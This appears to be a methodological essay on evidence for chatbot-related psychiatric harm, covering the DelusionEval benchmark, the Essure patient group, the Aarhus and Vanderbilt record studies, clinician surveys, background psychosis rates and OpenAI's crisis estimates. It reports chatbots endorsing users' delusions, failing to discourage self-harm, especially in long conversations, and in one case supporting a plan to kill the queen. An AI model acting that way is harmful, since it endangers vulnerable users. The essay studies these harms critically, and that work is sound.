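Conversations selected for harm are well suited to testing models, because a test needs realistic, difficult cases rather than a representative sample. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 users in the same collection of logs. Each model received the real conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and wrote the next reply. Another model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

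Across the four behaviours that concern delusions, the original chatbots' replies scored 86% and those of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 16%. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Moore and colleagues chose each stretch of conversation for original replies that showed one of the behaviours. They say this selection made a drop likely, and add that the original products may have had memory features or hidden instructions that the test lacked. When they ran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same conversations again, it scored only 50%. The gap between 50% and 16% is a fairer measure of the difference between the two models.

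When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. This suggests that the failure may be more common in long conversations, a hypothesis that a survey could hardly have produced. A safety check that uses only short conversations could miss the increase.

### An earlier patient group: Essure

Essure was a contraceptive device made of small metal coils that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes. The FDA approved it in 2002. In 2011 Angie Firmalino founded a Facebook group called Essure Problems, which grew to more than 27,000 members, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In 2012 the group began asking the FDA for meetings. A former FDA analyst told Type Investigations (2017) that the agency's 2015 hearing on the device probably resulted directly from the women's persistence.

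Most of the reports that FDA received about Essure from 2013 to 2015 came from women with the implant, according to the agency's *Problems Reported with Essure*. From 2016 most came from the manufacturer, Bayer, and many of these cited lawsuits. Bayer stopped selling the device in the United States at the end of 2018, yet the number of reports rose from 6,000 that year to 15,083 in 2019 and 16,086 in 2020. More than 90% of the reports in 2019 and 2020 cited litigation. Bayer separately submitted 57,802 events from social media posts it had received through the lawsuits, and some of these may repeat earlier reports.

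The suspicion turned out to be partly right. In 2016 the FDA ordered Bayer to run a study comparing Essure with surgical sterilisation, in which a surgeon closes the tubes. MedTech Dive gives the interim results from 2023:

| Outcome | Essure | Surgical sterilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Further gynaecological surgery | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Chronic pelvic or lower abdominal pain | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Abnormal bleeding | 21.6% | 20.8% |

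The first interim analysis, in 2020, had found a larger difference in bleeding (16.3% against 10.2%), according to Physician's Weekly. Medical Xpress (2022) described a separate comparison of insurance claims, which found fewer claims for pelvic pain after the Essure type of procedure than after surgery. But patients who had the Essure type of procedure were two to three times as likely to need a second sterilisation.

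Pain was the most common complaint in the FDA's reports, but the two comparisons disagree about it. The result for further surgery is clearer, though publicity may have affected it. Device removals account for part of the difference in further surgery, and a woman who had read hundreds of other members' stories might be more likely to ask for removal. *Social Support Among Women With Potential Essure-Related Complaints*, a study of one Facebook group, notes that researchers knew little about how members' stories affect one another.

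The Essure group helped bring about a study that the FDA might otherwise have ordered later or not at all. The reports could not show which complaints were more common after Essure than after surgery, because the FDA needed a comparison group of women who had undergone surgery instead.

### Better ways to collect accounts

Chatbot surveys also need comparison users. Researchers could recruit people who spend similar amounts of time with the same products, using an advertisement that does not mention harm, and ask them the same questions. Stanford SPIRALS, the research group behind the chat-log study, instead asks on its recruitment page, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This finds cases efficiently, but it discourages responses from people who haven't been harmed, who are needed for comparison.

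Adding comparison users would not correct for which people with delusions send in reports. In the invented example, validation would appear in 50% of a random sample of users but still in 80% of the reports with delusions. Researchers would also have to recruit people with delusions regardless of whether they blamed a chatbot, for instance by approaching every new patient at a clinic.

Better questions would help too. A form could first ask what the person came to believe, then offer a list of themes. It could name all the major products in random order and ask about good experiences as well as bad ones. Relatives and affected people should answer the same questions.

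Each report should also include how the person heard about the survey, whether they had already read about "AI psychosis" and whether they had a lawyer. If half of the people who came through news stories described a conscious AI, compared with a tenth of those referred by clinics (invented figures), the theme's overall frequency would depend heavily on how many people came from each source. This information need not identify anyone, so it could stay in the data after a support group removes names.

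The Hustle reports that the Human Line Project now vets participants because AI enthusiasts trolled its early meetings. Vetting keeps out hoaxes but could also exclude people who still speak fondly of their chatbot. A group that supplies research data should therefore record how many people it turned away and why.

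## Using clinicians' reports and medical records

Hospital records avoid one weakness of support-group surveys, because the patients in them came for treatment, not to report harm from a chatbot. A clinician has also examined each patient and recorded a diagnosis. But a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody brings it up and the clinician thinks it worth writing down. Research groups in Denmark and Tennessee have searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots.

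### The Aarhus study

Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus searched the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The records contained 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, which they got from ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients.

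Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these patients, suicidality or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. The other 16 fell into seven categories, including mania, obsessions and anxiety, with fewer than five patients in each. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

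The researchers used a broad standard for possible harm, which included patients whose delusions were about a chatbot and patients who had asked one about suicide methods. A patient could therefore count even if the chatbot had responded only with a helpline number, or if their delusion would otherwise have been about something else, such as the television. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the notes what would have happened without the chatbot.

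Only 0.23% of the patients had any note that mentioned a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19.2% of young Americans had used one for mental health advice, and 27.7% of those who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician. The two populations differ in country, age and period, but the roughly hundredfold gap suggests that the Danish notes left out most patients who used chatbots. Of the young Americans who had used a chatbot this way, 63.3% had told nobody, so a clinician who doesn't ask will often not find out.

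The 38 cases are therefore a poor estimate of how many patients chatbots may have harmed. The counts of 38 and 32 also don't show that harm is about as common as benefit, because a clinician is probably more likely to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it made a patient feel less lonely.

Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent during the study. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributed part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and called the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". The researchers could examine the effect of awareness by plotting harmful and harmless mentions separately. If both grew at the same pace, wider use or general awareness of chatbots would be enough to explain the increase. A faster rise in harmful mentions would be more worrying, although publicity about harm could also cause it.

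Later accounts were more confident than the evidence allowed. In the university's press release, Østergaard said that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, although the release also stated that the study did not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD's incident monitor then logged the study as an incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), states that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

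### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). An apparent cluster is a good reason to search the records, but the patients who raised the suspicion can't also count as independent evidence for it.

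*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The notes dated from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. The researchers kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 people. Two raters classified 28 of them as having "AI psychosis", meaning chatbot use that worsened psychosis, and 17 as neutral users, such as people who had asked ChatGPT for recipes. The other 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.

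| | Psychosis-worsening use (28) | Neutral use (17) | AI in delusions, no documented use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| Male | 19 (68%) | 15 (88%) | 14 (50%) |
| First psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |
| Schizophrenia | 7 (25%) | 8 (47%) | 5 (18%) |
| Unspecified psychosis | 8 (29%) | 0 | 14 (50%) |

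The 28 patients with psychosis-worsening chatbot use made up 0.013% of everyone who had received mental health care, and would make up a larger share of patients with psychosis. In Aarhus, the 11 patients with delusions made up 0.02% of all patients. The two figures may be similarly low because chatbots rarely worsen psychosis, or because clinicians in both places rarely wrote about chatbots.

The main finding was that first episodes were more common among patients with psychosis-worsening use than in either of the other groups. Co-author Julia Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable. Some first-episode patients had presumably had another mental illness before, since 16 of the 28 had already stayed in a psychiatric hospital, and at least five of those 16 must have been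 among the 17 first-episode patients.

The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the study, so about 16 cases would fall in it if they were spread evenly. Growing use and growing awareness among clinicians could explain some or all of the difference. Dates for the neutral group would help test this. If about 85% of the harmless mentions also came after May 2024, there would be little reason to blame GPT-4o.

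### Why a first episode prompts more questions

When a young man becomes psychotic for the first time, hospital staff look for an explanation by testing him for drugs, interviewing his parents and asking what has changed in recent weeks. Parents who have read about "AI psychosis" may raise the subject themselves. A man on his sixth admission for schizophrenia already has a diagnosis, so staff may mainly want to know whether he stopped taking his medication.

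Au Yeung and colleagues argue that recognising AI-associated psychosis could ensure that clinicians routinely ask about chatbots when assessing new-onset psychosis. This may be good care, but if clinicians asked only these patients, medical records would exaggerate the link between chatbots and new-onset psychosis.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 100 patients in their first episode of psychosis and 300 who have had earlier episodes, and chatbots have worsened the illness of 10% of each group. Clinicians ask half of the first-episode patients about chatbots but only a tenth of the others, so they record five cases in the first group and three in the second. First-episode patients make up 63% of the recorded cases, close to Vanderbilt's 61%, although they were at no greater risk.

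Vanderbilt's neutral group partly guards against this bias. If clinicians asked first-episode patients about chatbots more often, they should also have found more harmless use among them, yet only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. But this assumes that clinicians record harmless use. A doctor assessing a psychotic patient in an emergency might not note that he uses ChatGPT for recipes, while a therapist who sees someone with schizophrenia every week has many more chances to mention it. The neutral users fit the second case fairly well, since 14 of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and eight had schizophrenia.

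The study also has no group of patients known not to use chatbots. It can compare kinds of recorded AI involvement, but it can't show whether chatbot users become psychotic more often than other people.

### The four roles of a chatbot

The Vanderbilt raters also sorted the 28 patients by the role the chatbot seemed to have played. They used four categories that the computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous had proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Torous explains the categories in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

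| Role | Meaning | Torous's example | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | A person who was unlikely to develop the illness starts using a chatbot and becomes ill | 3 |
| Amplifier | It worsens existing symptoms | A patient who was managing an illness well stays up all night in a romance with a chatbot | 18 |
| Coauthor | It builds a harmful story with the user and encourages risky acts | A British teenager entered Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had supported his plan | 0 |
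| Object | It becomes the focus of a delusion | A person developing schizophrenia believes that a chatbot has supernatural powers | 6 |

The raters put one patient in none of the categories. They agreed on 83.3% of their ratings, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.68 if each rater used the categories in the same proportions as the final ratings. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the system. The roles also overlap, but the raters had to choose only one. For example, a chatbot that a patient believes to be a god can also keep him awake and agree with his other delusions.

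The share of amplifiers is high partly because of how the researchers selected the group. The raters had already limited it to patients whose chatbot use they thought had worsened psychosis, so the 64% is not evidence that chatbots usually make psychosis worse. Definitions of an amplifier also vary, and Torous reserves the term for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Only 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had been psychotic before, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes and would not meet his definition.

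"Catalyst" is the hardest category to apply, because it requires judging that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. In the "object" category, the chatbot may have had no effect on the illness. Torous says the person in his example would probably continue to develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot.

After reading press reports, Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic in Boston, but the wave didn't come. He considers catalyst cases very rare and complains that any case involving AI is now labelled "AI psychosis". His experience helps balance the press reports, but he relies partly on patients not saying that AI caused their illness, and many may not mention a chatbot or connect it with their symptoms.

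*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the preprint of the Vanderbilt study, calls AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". That is fair if it means that clinicians treat psychotic patients whose chatbot use seems to have made them worse, though the records cannot establish that it did.

### What surveys of clinicians measure

Surveys reach many more clinicians than a search at one hospital, but most have weak samples. The American Psychological Association started with the best sample, a random selection of licensed psychologists. It emailed them in April 2026 and sent up to five reminders. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, the researchers removed duplicates and failed addresses, leaving 19,727 eligible people, of whom 1,242 (6.3%) completed the survey.

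The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports survey responses from psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots. Of these psychologists, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 36% reported some dependency. But 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 68% had patients who felt supported or validated. The association presents validation as a benefit, although validation is also a suspected cause of harm.

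A random sample does little to prevent bias when 94% of the people sampled don't reply. As an invented example, suppose only 3% of the eligible psychologists had seen a patient with chatbot-related delusions. Suppose also that 20% of these psychologists replied because the subject interested them, compared with just under 6% of the others. About 9.5% of the replies would then report such a patient, which is about three times the true share.

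Even if every clinician responded, asking "Have you seen a case?" would measure the share of clinicians who had seen at least one case, not the share of patients affected. As in a clinical trial, the chance of seeing at least one case rises with the number of people observed. A clinician with n patients, who each have a risk p during the year, has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one case that year.

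Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients is a case. A therapist with 50 patients has a 5% chance of seeing one, while a hospital psychiatrist with 400 has a 33% chance. Surveys of the two professions would get very different results even though the risk to each patient was the same. Ten staff on a ward could also all report the same patient. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count each case once and know how many patients the clinicians had seen in the same period.

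Survey results can also be reported in broader terms than the question that was asked. In early 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 31 of the 93 who answered had "encountered a person using AI for mental-health purposes", either directly or through a close colleague. A patient who asks ChatGPT for breathing exercises fits that description but may not fit the original question. The respondents had also chosen to join a society for digital psychiatry and to answer a survey on "AI psychosis", so they may not be typical of clinicians.

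Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners, who reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. Unless the practitioners asked patients the same question in both years, the increase may partly reflect the subject coming up more often.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a *New York Times* article for which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, most of them negative. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she had assessed for violent felony charges in a year. Such accounts rarely include a denominator, as hers does, but people facing those charges are not typical of chatbot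 users.

Some of these patients may already appear in other sources. A Vanderbilt psychologist told the newspaper about seven patients in one year, and these patients could be among the 28 in the record study. Another account, of a healthcare professional who believed her dead brother was communicating with her, closely matches the published case from the University of California, San Francisco.

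### How selective questioning can create a link

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with delusions and 800 without. Half of each group use chatbots, so there is no association between chatbots and delusions. Clinicians ask 60% of the deluded patients about chatbots but only 10% of the others, and everyone answers truthfully. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Patients with delusions | Other patients |
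|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Actual chatbot users | 100 (50%) | 400 (50%) |
| Patients asked | 120 | 80 |
| Recorded users | 60 (30%) | 40 (5%) |
| No recorded use | 140 | 760 |

A researcher who treated everyone without recorded use as a non-user would compare 30% with 5%:

Odds ratio = (60 × 760) / (140 × 40) ≈ 8.1

In the Vanderbilt data, the odds of a first episode were about seven times as high among patients with psychosis-worsening use as among neutral users. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.3 to 12.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference shows how large an effect selective questioning can have.

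The error disappears if the researcher looks only at patients whom clinicians asked about chatbots. Among them, half of the deluded patients (60 of 120) and half of the others (40 of 80) used chatbots, so the odds ratio is 1. A box on the form for "asked about chatbots" would have prevented the mistake. The box would not help if clinicians chose whom to ask based on hints of chatbot use, such as a patient's constant references to his phone, because the patients they asked would then be unusually likely to be users.

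Changes in how often clinicians ask about chatbot use can also create a false trend in the records. If clinicians asked 5% of patients with delusions in one year and 60% three years later, recorded use would rise twelvefold even if actual use stayed the same.

### Expectations and the interpretation of notes

Selective questioning affects which cases enter the records. Confirmation bias also affects how people read those records, because they tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. A note might read, "Awake all night discussing his mission with ChatGPT." One rater could conclude that the chatbot reinforced a delusion, and another that the man was manic and would have talked to anyone.

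Many clinicians expect AI to harm mental health. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports that half of more than 2,000 psychiatrists predicted that AI would worsen mental health in society, while 24% predicted an improvement. In the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), nearly 71% of more than 770 counsellors expected a decline. Østergaard, who was already "quite certain" of a causal link, had been receiving messages from users and especially their relatives since 2023, according to Aarhus University. People who write to a psychiatrist known for warning about chatbots are likely to have had bad experiences.

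Clinicians' expectations can change even a basic diagnosis. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologist Maurice Temerlin had clinicians listen to an interview in which an actor played a mentally healthy man. Some first heard a respected colleague remark that the man seemed neurotic but was really psychotic. Of the 25 psychiatrists who heard the remark, 15 diagnosed psychosis, while nobody in the comparison groups did.

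Temerlin tested diagnosis, not judgements of cause, so his result cannot show how much bias affected the chatbot studies. But in both the Aarhus and Vanderbilt studies, members of the research team rated the notes, and they knew the hypothesis and could see the references to chatbots. They often had only brief notes from which to judge whether a chatbot had made someone worse.

### Asking every patient the same questions

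A hospital could avoid selective questioning by asking every new patient about chatbot use, whatever the diagnosis. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* describes a German university clinic that collected this information from consecutive outpatients over six months. Those patients were seeking psychotherapy, so a study of psychosis would need to question consecutive patients on wards and in emergency departments.

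Routine questions can also uncover harms that clinicians did not expect. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, two clinicians in Nigeria added questions about AI to their routine interviews with 28 patients and assessed suicidality with a standard scale. Three patients (11%) said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them, whereas most researchers worry about chatbots flattering users. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 27%. The clinicians adapted their questions from an AI anxiety scale, which would tend to bring out bad experiences more than good ones.

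Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take a "technological history" as part of every assessment. The London case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models patients use, why and how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. For surveillance, the form used to record this history should list "does not use chatbots", "declined to answer" and "not asked" as separate answers. Clinicians should also record whether chatbots have made anything better or worse. If they recorded only harm, a chatbot that harmed 5% of patients and helped 30% would look the same as one that harmed 5% and helped nobody.

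Some patients will admit to using a chatbot but not say what they discussed. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, points out that the undisclosed content can itself be clinical evidence. A clinician could offer to go through a recent chatbot conversation with the patient, provided they offer this to every patient and not only those with strange beliefs.

### Blinded raters and control cases

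Researchers can reduce confirmation bias by dividing the work between two teams. One team would date the first symptoms and rate their severity each week, using notes from which someone else had removed every reference to chatbots. The other would record the dates and amount of chatbot use without seeing the diagnosis. An analyst would then combine the two timelines. The researchers should define "worsening" beforehand, for example as a rise of two points on a symptom scale within 14 days of heavier use.

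Deleting the word "ChatGPT" may not be enough, because raters could easily guess what was removed. Researchers could replace the name with a neutral phrase such as "an online service" and mix in notes about patients preoccupied with social media, video games or television. Afterwards, the raters should guess which patients had used a chatbot. If their guesses were no better than chance, the blinding worked. Blinding would probably fail for many patients whose delusions are about the chatbot itself, like the six "object" cases at Vanderbilt, so researchers should report those separately.

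The same method could measure how much expectations affect psychiatrists' judgments. Researchers could give one group of psychiatrists notes that mention a chatbot, and another group the same notes with the chatbot replaced by an internet forum. If the first group judged that the technology had worsened the illness in 60% of cases and the second in 35% (invented figures), the difference would reflect what psychiatrists believe about chatbots.

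Control cases would show what the notes look like when nobody suspects harm. For each patient with psychosis, researchers could choose others of similar age who came to the same clinic in the same month with a different problem, then ask every patient the same questions. The month matters because chatbot use and public awareness have changed quickly.

Researchers at Aarhus or Vanderbilt could run a cheaper check on existing records by searching the same notes for other everyday technologies, such as YouTube or video games. If clinicians mentioned those more often in first episodes too, much of the excess of chatbot mentions would probably be due to more thorough history-taking. An excess confined to chatbots would be harder to explain that way, although news stories about "AI psychosis" could still have led clinicians to ask about chatbots in particular.

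## Relating reports to the number of users

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Even if the risk to each user and the share of harms reported had stayed the same, reports would have risen about sixfold. To tell whether the risk itself has grown, an analyst has to divide the number of cases by the exposure, meaning how many people use the product or how much they use it. Epidemiologists often measure exposure in person-years. One person who uses a chatbot for a year contributes one person-year, and 52 people who each use it for a week together contribute the same amount.

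Which of two chatbots appears safer can depend on whether cases are counted per user or per hour of use. Suppose chatbots D and E have 100 million users each, and 50 of D's users and 150 of E's develop delusions. D's users average 10 minutes a day and E's average 60. E has three times as many cases per user but half as many per hour of use. Dividing by hours makes more sense if the risk builds up with use, but nobody knows whether it does.

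A count of users also doesn't reflect how unevenly they use the product. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If the danger comes from long sessions, average use is a poor measure of risk.

The number of users can change quickly too. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Dividing November's cases by September's users would overstate the rate by a fifth.

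### How many cases would occur by coincidence

Some people will develop psychosis while using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect on mental health. To estimate how many, an analyst needs the background rate, which is how often the illness occurs in comparable people regardless of the product. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, reviewed 177 publications and estimated a pooled rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Together these figures give

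Expected new cases = 900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 239,000 a year

That is about 4,600 a week. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate, 22.0 to 31.7, gives a range of 198,000 to 285,000 a year. With 1.2 billion users, the central estimate would be 319,000. If 900 million people use ChatGPT in any given week, their use adds up to 900 million person-years over a year, even if they are not the same people every week.

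Raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports that the Human Line Project's survey collected. Coincidental cases alone would produce about 102 reports a year if one in 2,300 of them led to a report. The number of reports therefore can't show that chatbots cause psychosis.

The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are safe, either. Suppose they caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, similar to the invented rate in the first section. That would add 9,000 cases a year to the 239,000, an increase of less than 4%. The uncertainty in the background rate is many times larger, so nobody could detect the increase by comparing totals.

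A narrower question gives a more useful comparison. Suppose 1% of the 900 million users start talking to ChatGPT for several hours a day at some point in the year (another invented figure). At the background rate, the number who would develop a psychotic disorder in the following 30 days is

9,000,000 × (30/365) × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 197

If a complete count found 2,000 such cases, ordinary coincidence would be a poor explanation. Reverse causation would still be possible, since the expected number would be much higher than 197 if many of these people were already becoming ill when they started using chatbots heavily.

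### Why users may differ from the general population

The rate of 26.6 covers only first episodes in adults aged 18 to 64, so an analyst should not compare it with a count that includes relapses or people outside that age range. Of the studies behind the rate, 79% were in Europe, 6% in Asia and 1% in Africa. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Many new users therefore live where the background rate is least certain.

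Rates also differed greatly between studies, and chance explained at most 1.5% of that variation. The interval of 22.0 to 31.7 is for the average across studies, and the rate in a particular country could lie well outside it. Registers covering a whole health system gave schizophrenia rates about 2.5 times as high as studies that counted people when they first came to a service. An analyst who compared chatbot cases from a thorough search with a background rate from a less thorough one could see an excess that didn't exist.

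The sex ratio of ChatGPT users would have little effect on the expected number of cases. Jongsma and colleagues found that men develop psychotic disorders 1.44 times as often as women. Even if every user were male, the expected number would be only about 18% higher than if users were split equally between the sexes.

Age and mental health may matter more, since psychosis often begins in young adulthood. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* found that 24% of the American adults surveyed used chatbots for their mental health. These people were more likely to be young and male than other participants, and had poorer mental health. They are only some of the people who use chatbots, but probably the ones most likely to appear in reports of psychiatric harm.

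Suppose that some people have five times the ordinary risk of psychosis, and that they make up 5% of the general population but 10% of ChatGPT users (invented figures). If the ordinary risk is 1, the average risk is 1.2 in the general population and 1.4 among users. The expected number of coincidental cases rises from 239,000 to about 279,000. An analyst who used the general rate would wrongly blame ChatGPT for about 40,000 cases.

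Users could also be healthier than average in some ways, for instance because many people use chatbots at work. A better calculation would apply a separate rate to each combination of age, sex, country and psychiatric history, then add up the expected cases. Companies would have to report how many users are in each group, but most know little about their users' psychiatric histories.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

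OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis. The last column of the table below applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
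| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions and used a system that flags matching conversations. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its methods and users change. It did not publish the system's error rates, but said in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in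 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of every million users show real signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The system flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 540 other users, or about one in 1,850. That makes 700 flagged users, or 0.07% of the total, and 77% of them are false positives. The estimate could also be too low. If the system made no false positives but missed half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%. In either case, the estimate would leave out people who are psychotic but never mention it to ChatGPT.

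The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share concerning mental health depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined that category. The share was 0.21% under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

OpenAI's figure and the background rate count different groups of people, so the gap between them doesn't show that ChatGPT causes an epidemic. At 900 million users, 0.07% is 630,000 people in a week, while the background rate predicts only 4,600 people falling ill for the first time. The 630,000 would also include people who have been ill for years, people with mania and false positives. If 0.4% of users had a continuing psychotic illness (an assumed figure), that would be 3.6 million people, nearly six times the number flagged. OpenAI's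 estimate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT having no effect on psychosis or a substantial one.

Converting a weekly estimate into a yearly one also requires knowing how often the same people reappear. If the system flagged 630,000 users each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 630,000 (the same people every week) to nearly 33 million (entirely different people each week).

OpenAI's February 2026 update described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new estimate of how many users are affected. OpenAI had already warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Outsiders could check the estimates if OpenAI gave them a random sample of flagged and unflagged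 conversations, with names removed, for clinicians to classify.

### Why the Vanderbilt figure does not confirm OpenAI's

The Vanderbilt record study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, states that its figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimates. The percentages look similar, but they measure different things:

| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
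| Who is counted | Users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seems to have worsened |
| Out of | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week | Everyone with notes from mental health care |
| Period | One week | More than three years |
| How cases are found | A system that flags conversations | A keyword search of clinicians' notes |

The Vanderbilt study counted patients based on whether ChatGPT had made them worse, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't depend on this. The Vanderbilt figure also depends heavily on the denominator. The study describes the figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but divides the 28 cases by all 215,712 patients, most of whom presumably had other problems. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the share among them would be 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

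Two estimates support each other only if an error in one would have made them disagree. Vanderbilt's figure was 0.013%. If its clinicians had asked about chatbots more often and recorded ten times as many cases, the figure would have been 0.13%, which would have been no reason to doubt OpenAI's. Vanderbilt counted people, yet its figure is much closer to OpenAI's share of messages (0.01%) than to OpenAI's share of users (0.07%).

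### When over-representation in reports implies a higher risk

Dai and colleagues have a test for groups that send more reports than their size would predict, and they worked out when such an excess implies a higher risk. The same reasoning applies when the group is one chatbot's users and the population is all chatbot users.

They define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person sends a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm:

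ρ = P(report) / P(harm)

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 users suffer a harm and the register receives 20 reports, so the ratio of reports to harmed users is 0.2. The ratio can exceed 1 because it includes mistaken reports.

Now suppose a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the users, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times that of the whole population. Then

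Relative risk ≥ β / b

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for everyone, including the group itself.

The proof has three steps. First, a group's over-representation, meaning its share of reports divided by its share of users, equals its reporting rate divided by the overall reporting rate. For example, a group with 10% of the users and 20% of the reports has twice the average reporting rate. Second, any reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio, so the over-representation is the group's relative risk multiplied by how many times as many reports it sends per harm as users overall. Third, if that multiple is at most b, the group's relative risk is at least its over-representation divided by b.

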